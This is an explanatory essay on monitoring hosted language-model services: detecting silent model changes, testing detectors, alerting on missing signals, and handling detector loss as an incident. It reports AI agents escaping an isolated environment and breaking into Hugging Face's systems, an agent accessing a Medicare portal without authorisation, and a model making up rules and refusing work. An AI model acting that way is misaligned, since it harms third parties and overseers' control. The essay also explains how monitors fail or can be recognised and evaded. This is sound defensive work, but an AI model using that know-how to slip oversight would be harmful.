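The later test by Chauvin and colleagues, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the first output token and no logprobs. It uses prompts, which they call Border Inputs, for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply.

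The test works because a low temperature setting, T, makes the selection less random. If only two tokens matter and the logprob of one exceeds the other's by d, the server selects the leader with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

At an ordinary temperature of 1, a small change in d barely matters. Close to zero it can matter enormously, but only if the tokens were tied:

| Lead, d | Leader's share at T = 1 | Leader's share at T = 0.001 |
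|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 99.995% |
| 1.99 | 88.0% | 100% |
| 2.00 | 88.1% | 100% |

At low temperature, a change that moves d, the gap between the top two tokens, from 0 to 0.01 turns an even chance between them into a near certainty. A change of the same size on an ordinary prompt, from 2.00 to 1.99, has no visible effect because the model still picks the same token every time. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the strength of the evidence in each reply grows without limit for almost any change to the model if the top tokens are tied, and shrinks to nothing if they are not.

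Exact ties between the top candidates for the first token should be very rare, but limited numerical precision makes close values equal, and random variation between requests can change which token is chosen. To find ties, the test sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any prompt that produces different first tokens. The researchers found at least one such prompt on 78 percent of 131 endpoints, although some of those endpoints generate reasoning first, which makes each request more expensive. Two endpoints hid their reasoning text, so the researchers could not observe the first token.

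After finding Border Inputs, the operator records a reference sample of n₁ replies to each. Later it collects n₂ new replies. In the simplest version of the test, an alarm goes off if any token appears in one set and not in the other. If k tokens are tied and nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most

k × (1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k × (1 − 1/k)^n₂

With two tied tokens, 50 reference replies and 3 new ones, this is 2 × (1/2)⁵⁰ + 2 × (1/2)³. The first term is negligible, and the second is 25 percent, the chance that three coin tosses all land on the same side.

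The opposite error is much rarer. If a change breaks the tie and the model now always returns the same token, the test misses it only if all 50 reference replies happened to contain only that token. The probability of that is (1/2)⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵.

A false-alarm rate of 25 percent would make a one-prompt test useless on its own, so the researchers use five prompts. If an alarm required each prompt's three replies to be identical, an unchanged model with five even ties would trigger it with probability (1/4)⁵, or about once in 1,000 tests. But the test would miss a change that broke only four of the ties. Requiring four out of five would catch that change but raise the false-alarm rate to 1.6 percent. The researchers instead measure how far the new replies to each prompt have moved from the reference, as a total variation distance, and average the five distances. All these calculations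 assume independent replies, but three requests sent in the same second might agree because they reached the same chip in the same batch.

This test reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine small models, at a cost of about $2.20 a year. The best version of model equality testing reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

The researchers also tested 53 public endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8. A change counted as lasting if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. A shift from an even tie between two tokens to only one of them produces a distance of exactly 0.5. Requiring changes to last was sensible because testing 53 endpoints for 23 days makes 1,219 tests, which could produce one or two single-day false alarms even at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000.

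At least one of the eight has an explanation. According to its public changelog, Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters on 29 January 2026. A customer who kept the old name in the request would have received answers from the larger model. Two more cases involved a DeepSeek model that Together had also redirected days earlier, but they occurred on other providers' endpoints, so the connection is a guess.

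Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, and 23 days is a short period, so this doesn't show that changes have become more common.

### Changes that the tests misread or miss

Either test can raise an alarm when the model hasn't got worse. In one of the 37 suspected changes, on a model hosted by Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the host had probably made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens. Calder could follow up an alarm with its 200 fare questions and 200 mock emails, which measure what it cares about but are too slow and expensive to run every hour.

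The tests can't identify the cause either. New parameters, a different system prompt, updated server software and different chips can all change the same results. Calder would have to ask its host, and Lambda's and Nebius's replies suggest it might not get an answer. It could also send the same prompts to its second host. If only one host's results changed, the cause is probably at that host and not in Calder's own gateway.

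The most serious gap is in detecting faults that affect only requests sent along rare routes. In both sets of experiments, the researchers altered the whole model, so every request was affected. Anthropic's misrouting affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks. If a wrong server had shifted each logprob by 0.5, the average over all requests would have moved by 0.004, or 0.08 in the worst hour, far below the field study's threshold of 1.0. With sticky routing, an auditor might have reached a healthy server every time.

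The compiler fault could also have escaped detection because it occurred in the selection of tokens, after the model had computed their probabilities. A server could therefore have returned normal logprobs beside a badly chosen token. Chauvin and colleagues mention a related weakness, which is that a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, without changing the first token.

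Some changes apply only to certain subjects. In the first two days after launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic secretly limited the model's help with building advanced language models. The measures could alter the prompt or steer the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that they affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). Sending the model the letter "x" every hour would almost certainly not have detected them.

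User complaints alone can't establish whether the served model has changed. In November 2026 some users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. Anthropic denied it and said some tasks went unfinished because Claude was too cautious, making up rules during a long task and then following them too strictly. The company had observed the same behaviour in models without the latest changes to training, such as Opus 5.5.

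A dishonest provider could also easily recognise the test, because the same one-letter prompt arrives every hour. It could then keep sending that prompt to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. A customer can make the test harder to recognise by varying the prompts.

Calder can reduce the gap for rare routes by sending test prompts along every route it uses, including long conversations, streamed replies and requests with tools. It still can't choose which of the host's servers answers, so only the host can track logprobs on each one separately.

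### The case for unannounced updates

Providers have reasons not to announce every change. They constantly adjust their software and hardware, and most adjustments are not meant to affect answer quality. Anthropic says it aims for the same quality on every kind of chip, which is a weaker promise than identical numerical outputs. A provider that reported every tiny shift in logprobs would send customers many notices that few could use.

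A provider may also keep a change quiet for security reasons. If it altered the model because someone found a way around its safety training, an announcement could direct attackers to customers who still use the old version. Commercial rivalry can be another reason for secrecy. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 were meant to stop people from using Claude to develop other AI models, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026).

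Anthropic withdrew the hidden measures on 10 June, admitted that it had been wrong not to tell users, and now displays a message when it blocks such a request. Chauvin and colleagues want providers to go further and disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, because even a harmless one can spoil a scientific comparison. Even an update that improves the answers can spoil a detector such as Calder's confidence detector.

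Security and competition justify keeping the details of a change secret for a while, but they are much weaker reasons to hide that a change happened. A dated changelog entry, such as Together's for the Mistral model, gives an attacker little useful information and lets a customer match an alarm to its probable cause.

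## Testing detectors and raising alerts when signals stop

If a model update changes the style of the reasoning text, Calder's reasoning detector may stop flagging anything while the presence rate stays at 99 percent. Planted instructions are so rare that Calder would need days without a flag to have good evidence of the fault, but a known-positive test, which a working detector must flag, can reveal it within minutes.

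### What to send

Calder can test the confidence detector by asking the model for 40 random digits. If the model gave all ten digits an equal chance, each digit would have a logprob of −2.30, far below the detector's threshold of −1.0. Real models favour some digits, so Calder should first check the average logprob on a healthy system.

A violent passage from a crime novel would work as a test input for the content detector. It doesn't help anyone commit a crime, but the host's input classifier should rate it medium or high for violence. The output classifier needs a separate test, such as asking the model to repeat the passage, which works only if the model doesn't refuse.

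The reasoning detector is harder to test, because a healthy assistant nearly always ignores an instruction planted in a mock supplier's email, which leaves the detector with nothing to flag. Calder can therefore run a test conversation with standing instructions that tell the model to do what the email says. The tool-call log should then contain a refund that the customer did not ask for, and the reasoning should show that the email prompted it. The booking is fake, and the test version of the refund tool pays nothing.

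Some providers offer a ready-made test. In 2025 Anthropic published a string of characters that made Claude's API return a refusal, so that developers could check how their applications handled one. Such a test can show that a refusal reaches the application, but it is weak evidence that the classifier still recognises harmful text, because the string is harmless. Frichette, writing on the website Hacking the Cloud, also warns that an attacker who can get the public string into a prompt can force refusals. Calder should write its own tests, keep them private and vary the wording.

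### Keeping tests apart from real traffic

If Calder tests three detectors on two hosts every five minutes, it will send 1,728 tests a day, about 4 percent of its traffic. The reasoning detector would raise 576 test flags a day in addition to its usual 20 real ones. If all of them went to the duty staff, 97 percent of the reasoning flags in the queue would be tests. The tests would also distort the metrics, making the share of exchanges that the content detector flags appear to rise from 0.2 percent to about 1.6 percent.

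Calder can avoid this by giving each test a random, single-use number and storing the number in a private register. When a flag arrives, a program looks for its number in the register. If it finds a match, it marks the test as passed, updates the "verified" time in the capability report and removes the flag from the queue. A fixed label such as "test=true" would be simpler but dangerous, because an attacker who learned it could attach it to a real attack and the program would remove its flag. The register should be invisible to the model and the detector, so they can't treat tests differently from real traffic.

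Tests can also affect enforcement, because a host may count the flagged exchanges from each user code and suspend accounts with too many. Calder should reserve some codes for tests, so that violations never build up against a real customer, and tell the host about them in advance. The host should leave those codes out of its violation counts but still run its classifiers on them. Calder should make the same exception in its own rules for restricting abusive customers. It should also exclude test conversations from customer statistics, measurements of data drift and training data for detectors.

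Because of "sticky" routing, Calder should start each test as a new conversation under one of many accounts. Even then, a test every five minutes would reach any given server out of 200 only about once every 17 hours, so the host itself needs to test each server.

### How often to test

Engineers who design emergency valves and similar equipment have long had to plan for failures that nobody notices. A shutdown valve may stay open for years, and if it has rusted in place, nobody will know until it has to close. They therefore run proof tests, which are regular checks for hidden failures. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides, give a formula for the average share of time that a device spends in a failed state nobody has noticed:

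share ≈ λτ / 2

Here λ is the rate of hidden failures and τ is the time between tests. If λτ is small, it is the chance that the device fails between one test and the next. A failure is about equally likely at any moment in the interval, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval.

Suppose one of Calder's detection channels fails silently once per 1,000 hours, or about nine times a year. With daily tests, a failure goes undetected for 12 hours on average, so the channel is down without anyone knowing 1.2 percent of the time (0.001 × 24 / 2). Testing every five minutes reduces this to 0.004 percent.

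Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component that fails twice per million hours and is tested once a year, so it is broken without anyone noticing 0.9 percent of the time. Calder's channel fails 500 times as often, so it needs a test about every 17.5 hours to keep that figure at 0.9 percent.

The formula is an approximation that overstates the share when tests are rare. If failures occur at a constant rate, the exact value is

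1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

For weekly tests of Calder's channel, this gives 7.9 percent and the short formula gives 8.4 percent.

Software often breaks when someone changes it, so a constant failure rate is a questionable assumption. Calder should run the tests right after every release as well as on a schedule. The scheduled tests are still necessary because the host may change something without telling anyone.

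Finding a failure doesn't end the unmonitored interval, which lasts until someone restores the detection channel. Repair adds λ times the average repair time. If repairs take four hours on average, Calder's figures are:

| Time between tests | Failed but unnoticed | Under repair | Total | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 140 |
| One hour | 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.45% | 39 |
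| Five minutes | 0.004% | 0.4% | 0.404% | 35 |

When the test interval is shorter than twice the repair time, repair takes up more time than the unnoticed failure. Testing every minute instead of every five would save Calder only about 18 minutes a year, while cutting repairs from four hours to two would save about 18 hours.

An operator can take precautions during downtime it knows about, but not during a failure it hasn't detected. Lundteigen and Rausand leave repair time out of the calculation if the equipment is in a safe state while engineers work on it. Calder could do the equivalent by stopping the assistant from issuing refunds until the reasoning detector works again.

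The right test interval also depends on how often real dangers occur. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a rule of thumb that the rate of dangerous events multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1, so that a test finds a failure before a real emergency exposes it. Calder receives about one email a day containing a planted instruction that the detector should catch. With daily tests, the product is about 1, and a real attack is about as likely as a test to come first. Testing every five minutes reduces the product to about 0.003.

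If the detector failed nine times in a year and Calder tested it daily, about four planted instructions would arrive before Calder noticed the failures. Testing every five minutes would reduce that number almost to zero, but one or two more instructions would still arrive during repairs.

### Why a test must cover the whole channel

The proof-test formula assumes that a test detects every failure, but many tests, like FirstEnergy's server diagnostics, examine only one part of a system. HSE's guide gives the example of a valve that must close in an emergency. Engineers can fully test the valve only when the plant shuts down, every four years. At the example's invented failure rates, which total 0.016 a year, the valve would be in a failed state 3.2 percent of the time on average.

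The engineers could also move the valve partway every three months. This would detect sticking and one other fault, which make up 0.009 of the 0.016, and would reduce the average to 1.5 percent. Running the partial test every hour would only reduce the average to 1.4 percent, because the remaining failures would go undetected until the next shutdown.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, express this as a general formula. If C is the share of failures that the frequent test can detect and T is the time between full tests, then

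share ≈ C × λτ / 2 + (1 − C) × λT / 2

Suppose Calder tests the reasoning detector every five minutes by giving it a stored piece of suspicious reasoning, and that this would reveal 60 percent of the channel's failures. The other 40 percent occur at the host, in the gateway or in the queue, and only a full test, run weekly, can find them. The first term, for failures the five-minute test finds, is 0.0025 percent, and the second, for the rest, is 3.4 percent. Running one full test a day instead would reduce the total to 1.2 percent with far fewer tests.

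A full test of a detection channel follows the path of a customer's message from its starting point, through the gateway, the host and the detector, to the queue that staff read. Similarly, the guidance for Prometheus, an open-source monitoring program, recommends one test of an alert's whole route, from the first program that handles it to the email that someone receives, over separate alerts on each part.

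Partial tests still help find the cause. If the full test fails but the detector flags the stored reasoning, the fault is probably upstream or in the queue. The model may also not have followed the mock email's instruction, in which case the detector was right not to raise a flag. Calder can check this by looking for the fake refund in the tool-call log.

### Measuring how much a detector catches

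A single test usually reveals a complete failure but often misses a partial one. A detector that catches half of what it used to will still pass half of its tests. Calder should use an easy example for the frequent test, one that a working detector almost always flags, and measure recognition separately with a larger, harder set of examples.

Suppose Calder sends 100 difficult examples once a day, and a healthy detector flags 95 on average. If the results are independent, the standard deviation of the number of flags is

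√(100 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 2.2

One day the detector flags only 80, which is 15 fewer than normal, or about seven standard deviations. A result that low would happen by chance about once in ten million days, so Calder can safely treat it as a fault.

An alarm at 87 flags or fewer would go off by chance about once every two years. If the detector's true rate fell to 80 percent, the alarm would have a 97 percent chance of going off on the first day. A fall to 90 percent would trigger it on only about one day in five, so Calder should also watch the average over several days.

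The calculation overstates chance variation if Calder sends the same stored texts to the same detector every day. Many detectors always return the same verdict for the same text, so a single changed verdict would show that someone had altered the detector, its threshold or the software around it.

Calder also needs harmless examples that the detector should not flag. Otherwise, a broken detector that flags everything would score 100 out of 100 and appear to have improved.

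A changed rating is hard to interpret without a known correct answer. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a customer reported that Azure's content filter had begun to pass messages it used to block. The violence rating had fallen from "high" to "low", although the customer said nobody had changed the filter's settings. One message asked for technology news and another for news about Yemen. Both look harmless, so the new ratings may have been better than the old ones. Microsoft's support staff recommended filter settings and closed the case without confirming that the filter had changed. If the customer had kept a set of examples with agreed ratings, they could at least have checked whether the filter still caught clearly violent messages.

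### New kinds of input

When customers and attackers start sending new kinds of input, a detector can miss a growing share of real attacks while keeping its score on old tests. Kramár and colleagues measured this for their cyberattack probes. Their attention probes learn in training to give some tokens more weight than others. The long prompts in the study were mostly computer code and were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

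| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Attention, highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Attention, highest-scoring single tokens | 8% | 0% | 44% |

An operator who tested the ordinary attention probe only on short attacks would have measured a 90 percent detection rate, which was nearly useless for predicting how well the probe would detect long ones. Training on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The ten-token window did almost as well without that expense. The probe in the last row caught every long attack, but only by also flagging almost half of the harmless long prompts.

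Even after the redesign, the probe with the ten-token window missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The classifiers that used a language model also missed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11 percent of short attacks and 55 percent of long ones.

Calder should therefore add tests whenever its traffic changes, for example when customers start to upload long itineraries or write in a new language. It should report the results for each kind of input separately, because if long messages made up only 5 of the 100 tests, a detector that missed every long attack could still score 90.

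### Probes after a model update

Updates are a particular problem for a host that uses probes, because an update can change the activations a probe reads even when the customers' messages stay the same.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, updated the models and checked whether the old probes still worked. The test used AUC, a measure of how well a probe ranks the examples it should flag above the rest. Quantization lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of 840 cases. Additional training lowered it by that much in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method.

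Probes that looked for personal information degraded most, with large drops in accuracy in 57 percent of cases across all updates, compared with 8 percent for probes related to refusals. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still there, but the old probes no longer read it correctly. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split, in which training Qwen models to refuse harmful requests weakened existing probes, while quantization alone had no comparable effect.

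AUC depends only on how a probe ranks the prompts, so it can stay high when the threshold fails. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts and kept those thresholds fixed through 16 public updates of open models. When Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8 to 36.5 percent, while the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A uniform shift in logprobs would affect Calder's confidence detector in the same way.

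Most of the damage Shire and Kim found was an increase in false alarms. They made 18 comparisons, testing two of the updates on two datasets each. In ten comparisons, false alarms at least doubled, in the worst case from 1 to 15 percent, and detection also rose. Only the Mistral case lost detection on a similar scale, and the other seven comparisons showed smaller changes.

Eight of the ten increases came from the first group of tests, in which most updates replaced a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. The other two came from the second group, which covered later releases and training steps. But the groups also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

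A host can check for a shifted threshold by keeping a set of harmless prompts and counting how many the probe flags before and after each update. In the first group, Shire and Kim measured the false-alarm rate at many layers of the models. Counting flagged prompts detected 94 percent of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly ruled out such a change in 89 percent of the others. Duan's limits on AUC detected only 2 percent of the cases with such a change. Setting a new threshold on the same harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 1 percent in all nine comparisons.

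The host still needs harmful examples to check detection, because a probe with the right false-alarm rate can still miss too many of them. Duan had more success with a repair that maps the new activations back onto the old ones. It restored the ranking in all 111 cases that needed it. Shire and Kim found that such a repair kept the ranking but often left the false-alarm rate far from its target, so a host that uses it should also check the threshold.

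Both studies used small open models, and the results may not carry over to the largest commercial ones. But the checks need little enough compute that a host can run them before any customer uses an updated model. Duan recommends retesting probes after every round of additional training. Shire and Kim's results support also testing them after other updates, at the threshold actually in use.

Detectors that read reasoning text also depend on what a new model writes. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor.

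### Alerts on missing data

A test is useful only if someone notices when it stops running. The simplest alert rules compare a number with a limit, and such a rule may do nothing when there is no number to compare. Suppose Calder uses Prometheus to record the presence rate of reasoning text and writes these two rules:

```yaml
- alert: ReasoningTextLow
  expr: reasoning_presence_rate{host="host-2"} < 0.95

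- alert: ReasoningTextMissing
  expr: absent(reasoning_presence_rate{host="host-2"})
  for: 15m
```

The first rule raises an alert if the rate falls below 95 percent. If the program that calculates the rate crashes, Prometheus soon has no current value to compare. The comparison then returns nothing, which Prometheus treats the same as a healthy result. The second rule covers this case with the "absent" function, which returns 1 when no matching data exists. It raises an alert after the data has been missing for 15 minutes.

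The second rule needs to name the host. Otherwise, "absent" would return 1 only if the rate were missing for every host, so data from host-1 would hide the loss of host-2. Calder needs a separate rule for each host and each signal. An automatic list of hosts in current use would be a poor source for these rules, because a host that stopped reporting might drop off the list, which would remove its rule.

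Data can also be missing when nothing is wrong. If host-2 receives no traffic at night, there are no responses to calculate a presence rate from. Calder can record the number of responses separately or rely on its known-positive tests to maintain some traffic.

### Heartbeats

Rules inside Prometheus can't raise an alert if Prometheus itself has stopped. A heartbeat solves this problem if a second system receives it and raises an alert when the heartbeat stops.

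PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* shows a common way to build a watchdog alert. Its rule uses the expression "vector(1)", which always has the value 1, so the alert never stops firing. Prometheus sends the alert to an outside service by the same route as real alerts, and the service contacts someone if the alert stops arriving. According to Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*, likely causes of a missing alert include wrong settings, expired or incorrect credentials and a firewall. Any of these could block every real alert even when the detectors are working correctly.

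Stapelberg (2015) described a test alert that Prometheus sends once a day. If the alert doesn't arrive, the owner gets an email. A daily test may suit a home server, but at Calder a broken alert route could go unnoticed for most of a day. If Calder sends a heartbeat every five minutes and the outside service sends a warning after 15 minutes without one, the warning will come 10 to 15 minutes after a failure.

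An always-firing alert shows only that the alert route works, and it will keep firing even if the reasoning detector has been broken for a month. Calder can cover both the alert route and the detector with one heartbeat if the program that runs the known-positive tests sends it only after a test's flag has reached the staff queue. The heartbeats then stop if the host, gateway, detector, queue or testing program fails. Each detection channel needs its own heartbeat, because a shared one could keep arriving while one of the channels was broken.

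### Separating the monitor from the system

A monitor that fails together with the system it monitors can't give a warning. If Calder's outside service ran in the same data centre as its detectors, one power cut could stop both. A failed network connection, a failed login system or an expired certificate could do the same if they shared it. Alerts also need a route that still works when the monitored system fails, so a warning that the company's email is down should not be sent by that email.

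Grafana Labs' *How we use metamonitoring Prometheus servers to monitor all other Prometheus servers* (2021) describes an arrangement for a large company in which a handful of servers in different parts of the world monitor all the company's other Prometheus servers and one another. A mechanism similar to the heartbeat above protects the route their alerts take. If there is a failure in one region, servers elsewhere should therefore be able to report it.

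Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas show how much shared failures matter. Suppose Calder has two monitors that each fail silently once per 1,000 hours and get a test once a day. One monitor alone would be in an unnoticed failed state 1.2 percent of the time. If the two failed independently, both would be down at once for a share of

(λτ)² / 3 = 0.024² / 3 ≈ 0.02 percent

If 10 percent of each monitor's failures come from a cause that also stops the other, the share rises to about 0.14 percent, seven times as high, and these shared causes account for almost nine-tenths of it. Adding a third monitor with the same weakness would help very little. Calder would gain more by moving the second monitor to another company's data centre.

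A backup detector could fail as FirstEnergy's backup server did in 2003, for example if it ran the same faulty release as the primary detector or processed the same input that had crashed the primary.

### False alarms

Frequent tests on many channels can produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose a company larger than Calder has 50 detection channels and tests each one every five minutes. A healthy channel fails 0.1 percent of its tests by chance, perhaps because a request takes too long. The company runs 14,400 tests a day (50 × 288), so it can expect about 14 false alarms daily.

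If each channel fails once per 1,000 hours, there will also be about 1.2 genuine failures a day. More than 90 percent of the alarms will be false, even though each test is 99.9 percent reliable on a healthy channel. If someone spends ten minutes on each alarm, the false ones will take up almost two and a half hours a day.

The company can reduce the number of false alarms by waiting for more than one failed test. If the errors are independent, the chance that three particular tests in a row fail on a healthy channel is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The table compares four rules. The last column assumes a partial fault that makes half of the tests fail.

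| Alarm rule | False alarms across 50 channels | Extra delay for a complete failure | Average number of tests to detect the partial fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failed test | 14 a day | None | 2 |
| Two failures in a row | 5 a year | 5 minutes | 6 |
| Three failures in a row | One in 190 years | 10 minutes | 14 |
| Three failures in the last 12 tests | One in about 3.5 years | 10 minutes | About 6 |

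Requiring three failures in a row before alerting nearly eliminates false alarms and delays the alert by only ten minutes, but it is slow to detect partial faults. One successful test resets the count, so the company would need an average of 14 tests, or 70 minutes, to notice that half of them were failing. Alerting after any three failures within an hour detects the same fault in about half an hour. This causes more false alarms, but one every few years is easy to tolerate.

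These figures depend heavily on test failures being independent. A network slowdown can last for several minutes and make one test after another fail. Suppose the overall error rate is still 0.1 percent, but each failed test has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another failure. The 14.4 failed tests a day would then form about seven runs, a quarter of which would last for three tests or more. The company would get almost two false alarms a day instead of one every 190 years.

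Repeating a failed test immediately has the same weakness. Three tests within ten seconds would give a faster answer, but a brief network fault could disrupt all three. Repeating the test through a different network connection would be more informative. The company should also combine simultaneous alarms. If a shared network fault makes all 50 channels fail at once, staff need one message covering them all, because 50 separate messages could hide a different problem that began at the same time.

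Too many false alarms can cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly to alarms or begin to ignore them. To limit unnecessary alerts, the Prometheus guidance advises that one failed run of a regular job should not require a person to act, and that an operator who can't tolerate a single failure should run the job more often. Neither the guidance nor the calculation above measures how quickly people stop paying attention. The calculation shows how many alarms would be false, but two teams with the same number might react very differently.

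Calder can measure the effect on its own staff. Its program normally removes test flags from the queue, but it could leave one in at a random time each shift and record how long someone takes to respond. These three extra flags a day would add little to the roughly 500 that staff already receive. If the usual response time rose from 10 minutes to 40, or if nobody responded, Calder would know that the last part of the detection channel had weakened, even though every program was working. It should then look first at the confidence detector, which raises 400 of those 500 flags.

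## Treating the loss of a detector as an incident

When a known-positive test keeps failing, whoever answers the alert has to decide how serious the problem is. The assistant still works and no customer has complained, so a repair request for next week might seem enough. The argument for opening an incident immediately has three premises:

1. The decision to deploy the system assumed that the detector would work.
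2. Without the detector, the risk is no longer the one the operator accepted.
3. Harm that happens in the meantime may leave no trace.

If an operator loses the detector it relied on for evidence of harm, it could wait indefinitely for that evidence. It should therefore open an incident when it loses the detector.

### Testing the premises

Some companies have made access to a model depend on monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI paused staff access after the model took unauthorized actions, and restored limited access only after improving the model's training and adding a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. If that monitor stopped working, one of the conditions for restoring access would no longer hold.

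General policies are weaker evidence for the first premise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring as one of many sources for its risk assessments, alongside model evaluations, outside research and market analyses. A company can use monitoring this way without making a release depend on it.

Not every detector is essential to the decision to launch. Calder would probably have launched its assistant without the confidence detector, but not given it a refund tool without the reasoning detector. Calder should record at launch which detectors are essential, because after a loss, people who want to keep the service running will be tempted to decide that the missing detector was never essential.

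Losing a detector can greatly increase the share of harmful requests missed, even when other detectors remain. Suppose the lost detector caught 80 percent of harmful requests and a second one catches 60 percent. If their mistakes were independent, the two together missed 8 percent (0.2 × 0.4), and the second alone misses 40 percent, five times as many. If the second caught only requests that the first also caught, the share missed doubles from 20 to 40 percent. The operator also needs to check that the second detector still works, since a gateway fault that removes reasoning text might remove classifier verdicts too.

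A short loss may add very little risk. Calder receives about one planted instruction a day that its reasoning detector should catch, so it has a 0.7 percent chance of missing one during a ten-minute loss. That low risk justifies giving the incident a low severity, but it doesn't justify leaving the incident unopened, because nobody knows at the start that the loss will last only ten minutes. The estimate also holds only if attackers haven't noticed the loss or caused it.

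The third premise needs a qualification, because stored logs often contain traces of harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without authorisation. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had documented the event by 12 August, after a review of old runs. The evidence was already in OpenAI's records, but OpenAI found it only after a different incident prompted the review. Opening an incident when a detector is lost gives someone a reason to search while the logs still exist. Some evidence is never logged, though. If Calder's host never sent the reasoning text, a later search can't recover it.

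The strongest objection to treating every loss of a detector as an incident is the staff time it would take. A company with 50 detection channels, each of which fails once per 1,000 hours, would have about 438 genuine losses a year. If each loss took three people four hours, they would spend about 5,300 hours a year on them, or nearly three full-time jobs, and staff would soon treat incidents as routine. Most losses therefore need a much lighter response. For a minor loss, software can open a record, assign it to the engineer on duty and add the time of the last successful test, without waking anyone at night. Most false alarms can be avoided if the software opens a record only after more than one failed test.

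### Planned, announced and unexpected losses

An operator sometimes turns a detector off on purpose, for example to install a new version. This planned loss needs someone's approval, an end time and a temporary substitute. Calder could pause refunds for the 20 minutes the installation should take. If the detector hasn't passed a known-positive test by the end time, the loss becomes an incident.

Tests of dangerous abilities are a harder case. OpenAI runs some cybersecurity evaluations without the classifiers that protect its public products, because the classifiers would stop a model from showing what it can do. This is a legitimate reason, but removing the classifiers makes the remaining protections more important, and they need their own monitoring.

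Providers also have legitimate reasons to retire features, such as cost or the protection of trade secrets. A planted instruction does the same damage whether Calder lost its reasoning text to a fault or to a change the host announced, but an announcement gives Calder time to prepare. If the host announces in October that it will replace raw reasoning with summaries in December, Calder can test its detector on summaries, look for another host or remove the refund tool. If it has done none of these by December, the person who approved the launch has to decide again whether the assistant should run without the detector. If nobody at Calder read the announcement, the loss is unexpected and should open an incident like any other unexpected loss.

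Operators should open an incident as soon as a repeated test confirms the unexpected loss of a detector. They should involve security staff until someone finds the cause, since an attacker may have disabled the detector.

### The detectors in OpenAI's 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give enough detail to distinguish missing detectors from those that worked but did not lead to an adequate response.

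| Date | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July alert |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after agents had overloaded an internal service | Responders took the service offline and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
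| 8 to 13 July | Monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations | None. Agents broke into Hugging Face from 11 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

No reasoning monitors were in place. The security tools worked on three occasions, but the first two responses did not prevent the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

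The case shows that an operator should treat missing coverage of a risky activity as seriously as a broken detector, although it isn't direct evidence about what happens when a working detector fails. It also shows that declaring an incident may not be enough, since OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and the evaluations still resumed two days later.

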